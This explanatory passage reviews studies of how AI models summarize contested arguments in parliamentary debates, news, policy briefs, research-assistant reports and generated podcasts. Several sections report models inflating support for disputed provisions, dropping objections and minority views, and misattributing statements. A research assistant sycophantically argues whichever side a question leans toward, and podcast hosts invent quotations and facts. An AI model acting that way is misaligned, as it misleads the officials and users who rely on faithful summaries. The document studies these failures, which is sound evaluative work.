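In the invented passage about government approval of AI models, two experts support the proposal and two oppose it. Each side's arguments have a combined strength of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, so they cancel out and the proposal's score stays at 0.50. If a summary drops the objection about staffing, the opposing side's strength falls to 0.20 and the proposal's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.20) = 0.58. If it drops both objections, the score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68.

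Cunningham and colleagues compare the two graphs in several ways. They test accuracy by checking whether each provision's strength in the summary is within 0.1 of its strength in the source, and balance by checking whether it stays on the same side of 0.5. A simpler measure, the pro-con ratio, is the share of connected arguments that favor the provision.

| Version of the passage | Strength | Within 0.1? | Balance kept? | Pro-con ratio |
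|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: two for, two against | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| One objection dropped | 0.58 | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Both objections dropped | 0.68 | No | No | 1.00 |
| One argument dropped from each side | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |

The summary that loses one objection passes the accuracy test but fails the balance test. That failure seems fair, but the balance test is too sensitive when the source is evenly split, because even a change from 0.500 to 0.501 counts against the summary. It is too lenient when the source leans slightly. A provision that moves from 0.53 to 1.00 still passes, even though the summary has turned a close dispute into unanimous support.

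The last row of the table shows that a summary can drop half of the arguments and still score perfectly, as long as it drops them evenly. The version that lost its hedge would also score perfectly, since every argument starts at 0.2 however firmly its author made it. Replies to objections have little effect on the score. If the model tester answered the staffing objection, the reply would weaken the objection from 0.20 to 0.16 and raise the proposal only to about 0.52, so a summary without the reply would easily pass the accuracy test.

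### Results from the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku for comprehensive summaries of debates held between 2006 and 2008 and reported full results for two of them. The last two rows of the table give standard scores for comparison.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions that kept their balance | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
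| Provisions within 0.1 of the source | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Average pro-con ratio (source: 0.53 and 0.50) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

BERTScore was almost the same for all four summaries. In the first debate, Haiku's summary scored higher on entailment, although it was worse on every argument measure in the table. Sonnet's summaries scored higher on ROUGE in both debates, but they would have done so even if all the shared wording had come from one side.

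The researchers also listed seven provisions whose strengths in the second debate ranged from 0.47 to 0.60, so most were close to an even split. In Haiku's summary, all seven were between 0.82 and 1.00. Sonnet's summary was close to the source on three but put the other four between 0.78 and 0.90, so the better model also made contested provisions look widely supported.

One of the seven was a call for the EU to continue its "Better Regulation" programme. It scored 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary included only one attack, a complaint by Kyriacos Triantaphyllides that the report could worsen social inequality. It also described what "the consensus seemed to be". Sonnet's summary included six attacks, among them Triantaphyllides's figures on global inequality and Godfrey Bloom's argument that politicians nearly always waste the money they spend.

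### How far to trust the graphs

Scores with two decimals make the graphs look more reliable than they are. Haiku 4.5 drew the graphs because it cost less than Sonnet 4.5, but it matched the human labels on 68% of 481 test pairs, against 74% for Sonnet. The task is hard for people too. Coders who knew EU politics agreed on 77% of the pairs, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.30 to 0.54. Some arrows look doubtful. In the graph of Sonnet's summary, for example, one marks a complaint about slow decisions on energy policy as an attack on the Better Regulation provision.

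Strengths in long debates also tend toward 0.5 because of the arithmetic. Each extra argument adds less than the one before, so when each side has many arguments, both totals approach 1 and the gap between them shrinks. If 30 unanswered arguments support a provision and 15 attack it, its strength is 0.517. A summary that keeps one in five from each side, 6 for and 3 against, gives 0.625, so it would fail the accuracy test despite preserving the two-to-one ratio. The researchers also allowed arguments in a summary to support each other in loops, which they ruled out in the debates, and this may raise the summaries' scores further. They repeated the tests with starting strengths of 0.15 and 0.25 and reached the same conclusions, but neither change removes the effect of length.

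The pro-con ratio does not depend on length in this way. By this ratio, Sonnet's summaries were within 0.02 of the source on average, while Haiku's shifted toward support by 0.05 and 0.15. Opposite errors on different provisions can cancel out in an average, and two debates are a small sample. Even so, the evidence that Haiku left out opposition is stronger than the evidence that it turned an even split into 90% support.

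### Which speakers get heard

Argument graphs do not record who made each argument, and standard scores change little when a summary attributes arguments to the wrong people. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives an example in which John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money and Ringo wants pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's views got a higher BERTScore (0.72) than an accurate paraphrase (0.62).

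To fix this, they had another model, Qwen3, read only the summary and write down what each speaker had argued. They then compared this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech. The swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. The paraphrase now scores higher, as it should, but the margin is narrow, so the method is better suited to averaging over many speeches than to judging a single one. Three experts checked a sample of Qwen3's reconstructions against the summaries and judged 96% of them accurate.

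Cunningham, Cross and Greene applied the method to 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries in total. When they summarized a debate in a single step, the Claude models represented early speakers best, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored the last speakers and often omitted the middle ones. GPT-5 showed the least bias. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on speaker order bias in any of them.

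A hierarchical method worked better. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the supporting arguments and any proposal. In the one-level version, it then combined these notes into a summary of the debate. In the two-level version, it wrote one summary each of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all the speeches, then merged those. The table shows how accurately each method represents speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the study's published regression coefficients.

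| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-level | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, single step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, two-level | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, single step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, two-level | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The two-level method treated speakers more equally, partly by representing the first speakers less well. With Phi-4, it represented everyone about equally badly. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since GPT-5 in a single step represented middle speakers better than Sonnet 4 did with two levels. The one-level version is a risky compromise because, according to the same coefficients, it strengthened the bias toward the last speakers in Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

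Speaking order can skew a summary of a dispute when each side speaks in a block. If most opponents speak in the middle of a hearing, a summary by Sonnet 4 would underrepresent them even if the model favoured neither side. Models may also favour one side. Most of them represented left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties, mainly by including more of what their members said rather than by misquoting their rivals. In Phi-4, this difference became measurable only after the hierarchical method had reduced the effect of speaking order. Every method also represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when the models worked from the official English translation.

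### Minority views and false consensus

Officials sometimes receive hundreds of short comments on a dispute, as in a public consultation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarize such collections. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes daily life, 1,000 Americans each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought most people would disagree with them. All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than the other respondents. The gap reached 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI.

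The researchers also used software to find comments with unusual reasoning, and models represented these less well too, by 0.03 and 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so size alone does not explain the result. This group barely overlapped with the people who felt outnumbered, who often wrote tentatively, saying for instance that they would need more data to judge the tariffs. The researchers suggest that this tentativeness makes their views easier to overlook. A summary could likewise omit an expert who thinks the evidence is too thin to decide.

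These gaps are small, and a model judge built for the task measured them. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, which was better than general-purpose judges achieved but still leaves much of the variation in human ratings unexplained. The order of the comments made no meaningful difference, unlike in the parliamentary results. This may be because short comments are easier to use evenly than long speeches, or because the test did not require the summary to name who held each view.

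In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) propose working out what a group thinks in a separate step from writing the summary. Using film reviews, they had a model record whether each critic liked the plot, the pacing and other aspects of a film. A fixed mathematical procedure merged these records, and a model then put the result into words. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without this method, but it made results much more consistent across models.

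Like the hierarchical method, this approach makes the model review each contribution before it writes. But the merging step would need to change for policy work, because it picks the judgment that minimizes total disagreement with the critics, such as "mixed" for a film's pacing. If two experts want to require government approval for advanced AI models and two oppose it, "mixed" describes the group but not any expert's position. Officials need the separate positions and the reasons for them, so a policy version should group matching positions and keep conflicting ones apart.

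### Slant in news summaries

The findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether models add political slant to the news or remove it. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of articles about the same event from left, centre and right-leaning outlets. When each leaning supplied the same number of articles, the centre made up 4 to 22% of the summaries instead of a third. Most models leaned right, especially the larger Gemma 3 models, while the smallest Qwen 2.5 model leaned left. Medium-sized models were usually the fairest in their family.

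Xia, Batorski and colleagues tested the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 political articles (*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, 2026). About 28% of left-leaning and 33% of right-leaning articles got less slanted summaries, and about 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. When an article expressed anger, the summary was less angry 56% of the time.

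The studies tested different systems on different tasks and measured different things. Huang and colleagues used a classifier to sort the content of each summary into left, centre and right. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the slant of a text as a whole. A summary that gave half its space to each side could have almost no centrist content and still be rated neutral overall. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 came close to this split, with 48% left, 48% right and 4% centre. That may be a good summary for a reader who wants to know what both sides argue.

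The low figures for the centre may also be partly an artifact of the labelling. Huang and colleagues labelled the articles by publisher but used a classifier to label the summaries by their text. The classifier might have rated fewer than a third of the original articles centrist as well. The differences between model families are harder to explain this way, because the same classifier judged all of them.

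Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two. All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41% versus 23% of cases on average). After reading a sample, Xia and colleagues concluded that praise often depends on tone and selective emphasis, which are easy to remove, whereas criticism tends to be the substance of an article. In the parliamentary debates, criticism disappeared instead, so a fixed correction for pro- or anti-proposal bias would fail in one setting or the other.

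Misattribution is another risk when people partly agree. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences from the browser summaries, only 19 contradicted the article, but 11 of those credited a statement or action to the wrong person or group. A typical error merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y." In a summary of an expert dispute, the same error would make the experts appear to agree when they do not.

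### When neutral wording misreports an advocate

Both news studies treat neutrality as a virtue, and for many readers it is. Someone who wants to know what happened in a court case gains little from a reporter's anger. But an official reading an argument for a new law also needs to know how strongly the author believes it. Xia and colleagues recognize that removing emphasis and tone from journalism also loses some of what the writer intended.

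A small change in wording can turn an author's position into an open question. In one example, Comet wrote that an article "argues" that blaming Donald Trump for something is misleading. Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether" Trump was responsible, before describing the author's criticism of the opposing view. Edge also sometimes introduced its summaries as "neutral", doing so for 6.6% of articles favorable to Republicans but only 1.9% of those favorable to Democrats.

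The headline figures do not measure how often this kind of loss occurs. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to judge the slant of the writer's framing and to ignore views that the writer only quoted or described. A summary that accurately reports that "the columnist argues that the tax is unjust" could therefore count as neutral, even though the column was slanted. "The columnist discusses whether the tax is just" would also count as neutral, but it misreports the column. The share of articles with reduced slant includes both kinds of summary.

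Huang and colleagues scored summaries separately on two goals that can conflict. One score measures how neutral the sentences are in tone, and the other measures how well a summary keeps the sources' attitude toward the people and organizations they mention most. A summary of sources that harshly criticize a minister can't do well on both. None of the prompts the researchers tried changed the second score much, and the prompts meant to reduce bias also made summaries leave out more of the people and organizations in the articles.

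Research on writing assistance suggests that the shift toward neutrality extends beyond news. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, however, so the increase may have arisen because people without a firm opinion relied on it more.

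The same researchers also had models edit essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Participants' choices played no role in this test. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general edit of another passage, removed the arguments against self-driving cars and left only the case for them. Models can therefore make a text more partisan as well as less partisan. AI research assistants also sometimes give one-sided answers.

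Rewriting can also remove the reasons behind a claim. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1's rewritten arguments contained far fewer premises than the originals, partly because they were shorter. Their tone also became slightly more neutral on average. Officials can discount an advocate's tone, but losing premises is more serious because it keeps them from evaluating the missing reasons.

A better standard for contested arguments would require neutrality only in the summary's own voice. In the approval dispute, "a security researcher supports the proposal, arguing that such models may help attackers" reports the researcher's position accurately without taking a side. "Experts discuss whether such models may help attackers" is also neutral, but it leaves out the researcher's support for the proposal. An evaluator could test for this difference by scoring unattributed sentences for slant and attributed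 sentences for whether the person named would accept them. Someone requesting a summary could similarly ask for each expert's position and reasons by name instead of a neutral overview.

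## Tests on policy reports, policy briefs and research assistants

Officials also read technical reports, briefs based on research papers and, increasingly, reports with citations that AI research assistants compile from the web. Most tests on this material use one source at a time, so they show more about whether models misread facts or add claims than about how they balance opposing experts. An audit of research assistants comes closer to testing how they handle disputes, because it asked them debate questions.

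### Judging claims about RAND reports

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could tell how well a report supports a given claim. The reports came from RAND, a US nonprofit that does policy research. The systems sorted each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness, and their overall accuracy was 48 to 54%.

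The category names and most of the finer details below come from Pascal's *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, which is ChatGPT-5.5's digest of the study. It calls for some caution because it is itself a model's summary of a policy report. RAND's own overview confirms the accuracy range and mentions four of the six categories in similar words. The table applies the categories to the invented passage about government approval of AI models.

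| Category | Invented claim about the approval passage |
|---|---|
| Explicitly true | The proposal would require government approval before the release of advanced AI models. |
| True by inference | Half of the experts oppose the proposal. |
| Partly true | Both opponents argue that approval could delay tools that defenders need. |
| Divergent positions | The government should adopt the proposal. |
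| Contradicted | The model tester opposes the proposal. |
| Unsupported | The proposal would cost developers millions of dollars. |

The digest describes three systems. Standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, scored 48%. GraphRAG, which first links the documents' contents into a network, scored 54%. A long-context system, which gives the model much more text at once, scored 53%. With 240 claims from 14 reports, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

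According to one claim in the test, several outcomes related to teacher stress had all shown statistically significant increases. An expert rated the claim partly true because the report did not describe the increase in "difficulty coping" as significant. GraphRAG rated the whole claim true. An official would have trouble noticing such an error because most of the claim is right.

When the researchers merged the six categories into two, roughly true and roughly false, accuracy rose to 75–80%. This implies that in about half of their original errors, the systems chose the wrong category but within the correct group, and in the rest they chose a category from the wrong group. The merged test is also easier, because random guessing would score about 50% with two categories and 17% with six.

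Kewenig (2026) points out that using only two categories, supported and unsupported, hides whether a model quoted its source, paraphrased it or drew an inference from it. An official might accept a quotation or a paraphrase but want to check an inference. RAND's categories describe a statement's faithfulness to a report, whereas other six-way scales are used to judge whether a claim is true. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims on such a scale.

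The RAND test was probably easier than real policy work in some respects. OpenAI's o3 drafted the first claims, many of them superficial, and experts had to revise or replace them. Only 17 of the final 240 claims were rated highly difficult, and every claim concerned a single report. Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend adding claims that span several documents, including claims about where sources agree or conflict. The answer key also relied on individual experts' ratings without a separate check of how well raters agreed, so some of the systems' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, for example about whether a claim is explicit or inferred.

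Poorly prepared documents can also cause errors. Dzebo and Kappe (2026), in *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, describe how the Stockholm Environment Institute prepares policy documents for models. Staff removed headers, footers and margin text, and extracted tables and figures separately. The institute says this brought a "decisive improvement" in data quality. An office that uploads a raw PDF may therefore get worse results than a published test suggests.

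### Why 50% accuracy does not mean 50% false sentences

In the RAND test, the systems judged claims written by other people and another model, some of them deliberately false or misleading. The result therefore does not show that about half of the sentences in a model's own summary are false. For example, if a summary has ten sentences, all explicitly true, and a system labels four of them "true by inference", the system's six-way accuracy is 60%, even though the summary contains no false sentences.

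Writing a summary is also a different task from judging supplied claims. A writer can avoid the difficult claims, which would lower the error rate. But a writer can also leave out an objection, and a test that supplies the claims cannot detect that. Du and colleagues' test of hedges in clinical notes showed that a model can recognize a distinction and still fail to preserve it.

The RAND score is more informative about using a model to check a finished brief against its source. A model that misses the error in the teacher-stress claim would approve a brief that contained it.

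### Policy briefs written from scientific papers

*Sci2Pol* tests writing directly. The researchers collected 85 research papers, each published alongside a short policy brief by the same scientists. The briefs therefore show what the scientists wanted policymakers to take away. Of the 85 pairs, 65 come from four *Nature* journals covering energy, climate, cities and sustainability, and 20 come from the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*.

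Thirteen models wrote individual sections and whole briefs from the full papers. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the results against both the paper and the published brief. For a whole brief, it rated

- contextual depth, meaning whether the brief keeps the key findings, methods and context;
- hallucination risk, meaning whether every claim can be traced to the paper;
- readability and tone;
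- actionability, meaning whether the policy implications are concrete and tied to evidence.

Grok-3-beta had the highest average writing score, 86.7 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 86.2. GPT-4o scored 76.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.6. Claude ranked second of the 13 models at summarizing selected passages but 11th at writing from a full paper, so a good score on short passages is a poor guide to how well a model will write a brief from a long document.

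A paper on carbon dioxide removal illustrates the loss of detail. The scientists' brief reported that the most ambitious national proposals would add 0.5 billion tonnes of removals a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050, compared with 2020. According to the brief, the proposals would fall short of scenarios consistent with the Paris Agreement by hundreds of millions of tonnes in 2030 and several billion in 2050. GPT-4o replaced these figures with a general statement that the proposals were "not aligned" with the scenarios and relied heavily on land-based methods.

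Besides the numbers, GPT-4o's version of the findings also left out two of the scientists' points. The proposals come close to what is needed in a scenario where countries use much less energy, and it is unknown how far firm policies will follow the proposals. The low-energy scenario matters most for a contested argument, because someone who favors cutting emissions over building removal plants would cite it.

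Models also added advice. A paper on the economics of carbon removal warned that private owners could make windfall profits and described the trade-offs of capping them. Qwen3-8B's list of policy implications included public or cooperative ownership and replacing carbon taxes with progressive income taxes, neither of which the paper had proposed. Peters and Chin-Yee rarely found added advice in the plain summaries they studied, but asking a model for a section on policy implications comes close to asking for advice.

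The scoring penalizes unsupported recommendations, but it may not discourage them enough when experts disagree, because it also rewards briefs for being actionable. A brief on the approval dispute that ended with "adopt the proposal" would be easier to act on than one that set out four positions, but less accurate. The published briefs also present only their authors' view of their own findings, so a model could match one perfectly without mentioning a critic.

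### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. This required more than 85 examples, so *Sci2Pol* searched 5.6 million policy documents for ones that cited no more than three scientific papers, which gave 140,000 possible pairs of document and paper. Another OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-o3, kept the pairs in which the document centered on the paper, and 639 remained after further filtering. The same model then rewrote these documents in the style of three published briefs. The three fine-tuned models were therefore trained partly on another model's writing.

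The table shows average scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Summarizing passages | Writing briefs and their sections | Checking claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 → 78.3 | 65.8 → 77.6 | 76.3 → 80.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8 → 84.2 | 77.3 → 78.6 | 82.5 → 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.6 → 86.4 | 84.8 → 81.5 | 84.3 → 84.1 |

All three models became much better at summarizing passages, and the smallest improved at everything in the table. But the largest got worse at writing briefs, the task the training data was meant for, and neither Gemma model got better at checking claims. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B had an overall average of 73.43, compared with 73.35 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The researchers emphasize this lead, but it is far smaller than the margin of error, and DeepSeek-V3 still wrote better briefs.

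### The same source for different audiences

A committee chair and a technical adviser may want different summaries of the same report. The closest evidence on whether tailoring a summary to its reader affects its faithfulness to the source comes from medicine. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of the records of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and the organizations that pay for treatment. Williams told the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

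One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness. A score of 3 meant full faithfulness, 2 a minor problem and 1 a clear violation. Unsupported claims were the worst failure, with an average of 1.55, which means at least 45% of the summaries scored 1 on that aspect. The accuracy of numbers and other facts was the next worst, at 2.29. Selective reporting of favorable results was a milder problem, at 2.71.

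No audience consistently got more faithful summaries than the others. The summaries for patients tended to contain slightly more unsupported claims, perhaps because plain language requires more paraphrasing. This comparison is weak because the annotator scored, on average, fewer than six summaries for each combination of the three models and three audiences, and no second person checked the scores.

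Automatic scoring could not make up for the small sample. Williams also ran an entailment test on all 1,800 summaries, but its results barely correlated with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain was statistically significant but tiny, and it does not show whether the models added fewer unsupported claims.

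### Research assistants on debate questions

An AI research assistant searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. The assistant chooses the sources, so it can leave out one side of a dispute before it starts writing. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine such tools in August 2025. Some were ordinary AI search engines, and others were "deep research" modes that search in several steps and write long reports. Of the 303 test questions, 168 were about controversial issues and came from the debate website ProCon.

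Two measures apply only to the debate questions. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for the position in the question and one against it. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and a model judge also gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. A balanced answer therefore never counts as overconfident, even if its tone gets the highest rating.

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement. If a report has ten citations and seven of them have a source that supports the statement, its citation accuracy is 70%. A separate measure, unsupported statements, is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

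| System (August 2025) | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
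| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

Every system gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. Copilot did so almost every time but never in the most confident tone, so a reader could easily mistake the cautious tone for balance. More than 83% of the answers from Perplexity's ordinary search were one-sided, and more than 90% were very confident.

Deep research improved GPT-5 on all four measures, but the deep research modes of Perplexity and YouChat had higher shares of unsupported statements than those companies' ordinary search tools.

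Some of the one-sidedness came from the questions. One was, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A tool that simply answers this will list reasons why not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's deep research mode could argue either side of an issue, depending on which way the question leaned. They regard this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A staff member who asks why approval of AI models would fail may get a well-cited case against it and mistake it for a survey of the evidence. The audit did not measure how much a neutral question would help.

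The one-sidedness measure is also very lenient. A report with ten arguments for a proposal and one against would count as balanced, even though its pro-con ratio, the measure Cunningham and colleagues used for parliamentary debates, would be 0.91. Longer reports are more likely to include at least one opposing statement. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements and Gemini's 24, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from length. Reports from all the systems are probably more imbalanced than the table suggests.

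The figures for sources and citations are less certain. A model judge, GPT-5 by default, judged about 80,000 times whether a source supported a statement. Its decisions correlated at 0.62 with human labels on a sample of 100. About 15% of web pages could not be read, often because of a paywall, and a statement that relied on one could wrongly count as unsupported. The results table also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3%, while the text gives 40.3%. Differences as large as the one between GPT-5's two modes would probably remain if these problems were fixed, but smaller ones might not.

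### Checking what research assistants write

A report on a contested question can cite every paper accurately and still be unreliable, because the papers may all come from one side. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that citation checks also miss claims without a citation and accept claims from outdated or disputed sources. They therefore tested whether people and AI agents could check such reports against the wider scientific literature. Their results show how well the checkers performed but do not give an error rate for the reports.

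The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists and had research assistants write reports on questions from the specialists' own fields. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid some with known answers. Some of these were real sentences altered to contain an error, such as an overly broad conclusion or a missing qualifier. Without AI help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

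That result is worse than it looks, because four out of five hidden claims were bad, and someone who rejected everything would have been right about 80% of the time. The specialists must therefore have accepted many claims that they should have rejected. An official with less expertise and less time would probably do no better.

The specialists were much more accurate when they reviewed a dispute instead of judging a claim from scratch. In this method, an AI agent that disagrees with the current verdict on a claim has to submit its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decides which case is stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of the gain must have come from the agents, which supplied evidence the specialists had missed.

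A policy office could copy this division of labor by having a second model challenge specific sentences in a brief and a staff member rule on each challenge. The method would need to change for contested arguments, because *DeepFact* labels each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradictory according to the scientific literature. If experts disagree about whether regulators could judge AI models, the literature may not settle the question. The staff member would have to check whether the brief identifies who holds each view and includes the best-supported reply.

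### Documents on AI policy and defense

None of the studies above focused on a dispute about AI risk or national security, but two others used documents on related subjects. In *Talk to the NDAA*, Garrison, Fisher and Berge (2024) explored using RAG to summarize the draft National Defense Authorization Act for 2024, the annual bill that sets US defense policy. However, a bill doesn't include the arguments for and against its provisions.

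*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) tested question answering on AI policy documents. Finding better passages did not reliably lead to better answers, which is consistent with the small differences between RAND's three systems. For part of the evaluation, a small model, Mistral 7B, split the answers to 208 questions into separate claims and calculated how many followed from the retrieved passages. Like entailment scoring, this measure cannot detect when an answer leaves out an objection.

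## Tests of podcasts generated from documents

An official with no time to read a report can turn it into a podcast in a few minutes and listen on the way to work. The best-known tool for this is Google's Gemini Notebook, which added podcasts in September 2024, when it was called NotebookLM. Woodward (2026) announced the new name in July 2026 in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, and most published tests still use the old one.

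No published test appears to have used a dispute among AI or security experts. The closest case is a philosopher's account of what happened to the arguments in two academic papers.

### How a document becomes a conversation

The software works in two stages. A language model reads the document and writes a script for two speakers, called hosts, and a speech model then turns the script into speech. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) describes the second stage. The speech model receives the script with markers that show where the speaker changes. It predicts a sequence of small units of sound, more than 5,000 for two minutes of dialogue, which software then converts into audio. Google trained the speech model on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and then on unscripted conversations between voice actors that included "umm"s and pauses.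 Because the speech model works only from the script, a confident or breezy tone of voice may not reflect anything in the document.

The first stage, turning the document into a dialogue, changes the content more. In Latent Space's October 2024 interview *How NotebookLM Was Made*, product lead Raiza Martin called this step "inherently editorial" because the two hosts have "takes" on the material. Engineer Usama Bin Shafqat said that the hosts shouldn't make things up, but that being entertaining was a "central tenet". Martin added that the format was upbeat and that the hosts would find a silver lining even in a sad topic.

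A typical episode therefore contains questions, reactions, analogies and a closing lesson that the source lacks. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, showed how fixed this pattern is by generating 20 podcasts from a blank PDF. In one, a host claimed to quote the blank page: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." In another, the hosts read out what seem to be Google's instructions, including one to give a detail or quote that listeners would find "memorable or surprising". Following that instruction could be risky with a policy report, because the report's most memorable sentence may also be its least cautious.

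One host warned that the blank document offered "one particular perspective", so such a warning isn't evidence that the tool has compared the source with other views.

The model also fills gaps with background knowledge. Rettberg uploaded board papers from a Norwegian public university, and the podcast hosts placed the university in the United States and said it relied mainly on tuition fees. Norwegian public universities charge European students no tuition and get most of their income from the government. An official outside the US could get a similarly Americanized account of their own country's policy.

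Two voices can also give the impression that two people have weighed the argument independently. In the podcasts Rettberg studied, the hosts switched fairly randomly between explaining and asking, and never objected to a claim in the source. If an official uploads only a lobby group's paper, the listener may hear two friendly voices agree with it. Google's help page *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* describes the podcasts as an "objective reflection" of the sources, but a podcast that objectively reflects a one-sided source is still one-sided.

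The help page lists four formats. The default is the Deep Dive, a lively conversation between two hosts. The Brief has a single speaker and lasts under two minutes, the Critique gives feedback on a document, and the Debate is a formal argument between two hosts. The Debate seems closest to what an official needs for a contested argument, but researchers have mostly tested the Deep Dive. If the source gave only one side, the model would probably have to supply the other from its background knowledge, and the listener couldn't trace that side to any expert.

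### Scoring each turn for faithfulness

Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, ran the largest test so far. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Five models wrote podcast transcripts in which a host asks questions and an expert answers. GPT-4o then compared every turn (one speaker's uninterrupted contribution) with the source and scored it from 1 to 5.

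| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source explicitly supports every claim. |
| 4 | The source supports the main claims, and the rest are very minor inferences. |
| 3 | The turn is connected to the source but includes unsupported claims or examples. |
| 2 | The turn makes several significant unsupported claims. |
| 1 | The turn contradicts the source or has nothing to do with it. |

A transcript's score is the average of its turns' scores. The score measures faithfulness to the source document, so a true statement can lower it if the document doesn't support it. In one example, NotebookLM made a podcast from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, but ChatGPT did not exist when the paper was published.

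GPT-4o's own transcripts scored highest, averaging 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's at 3.75. Across all five models, policy documents had the highest average score (4.05) and academic papers the lowest (3.38).

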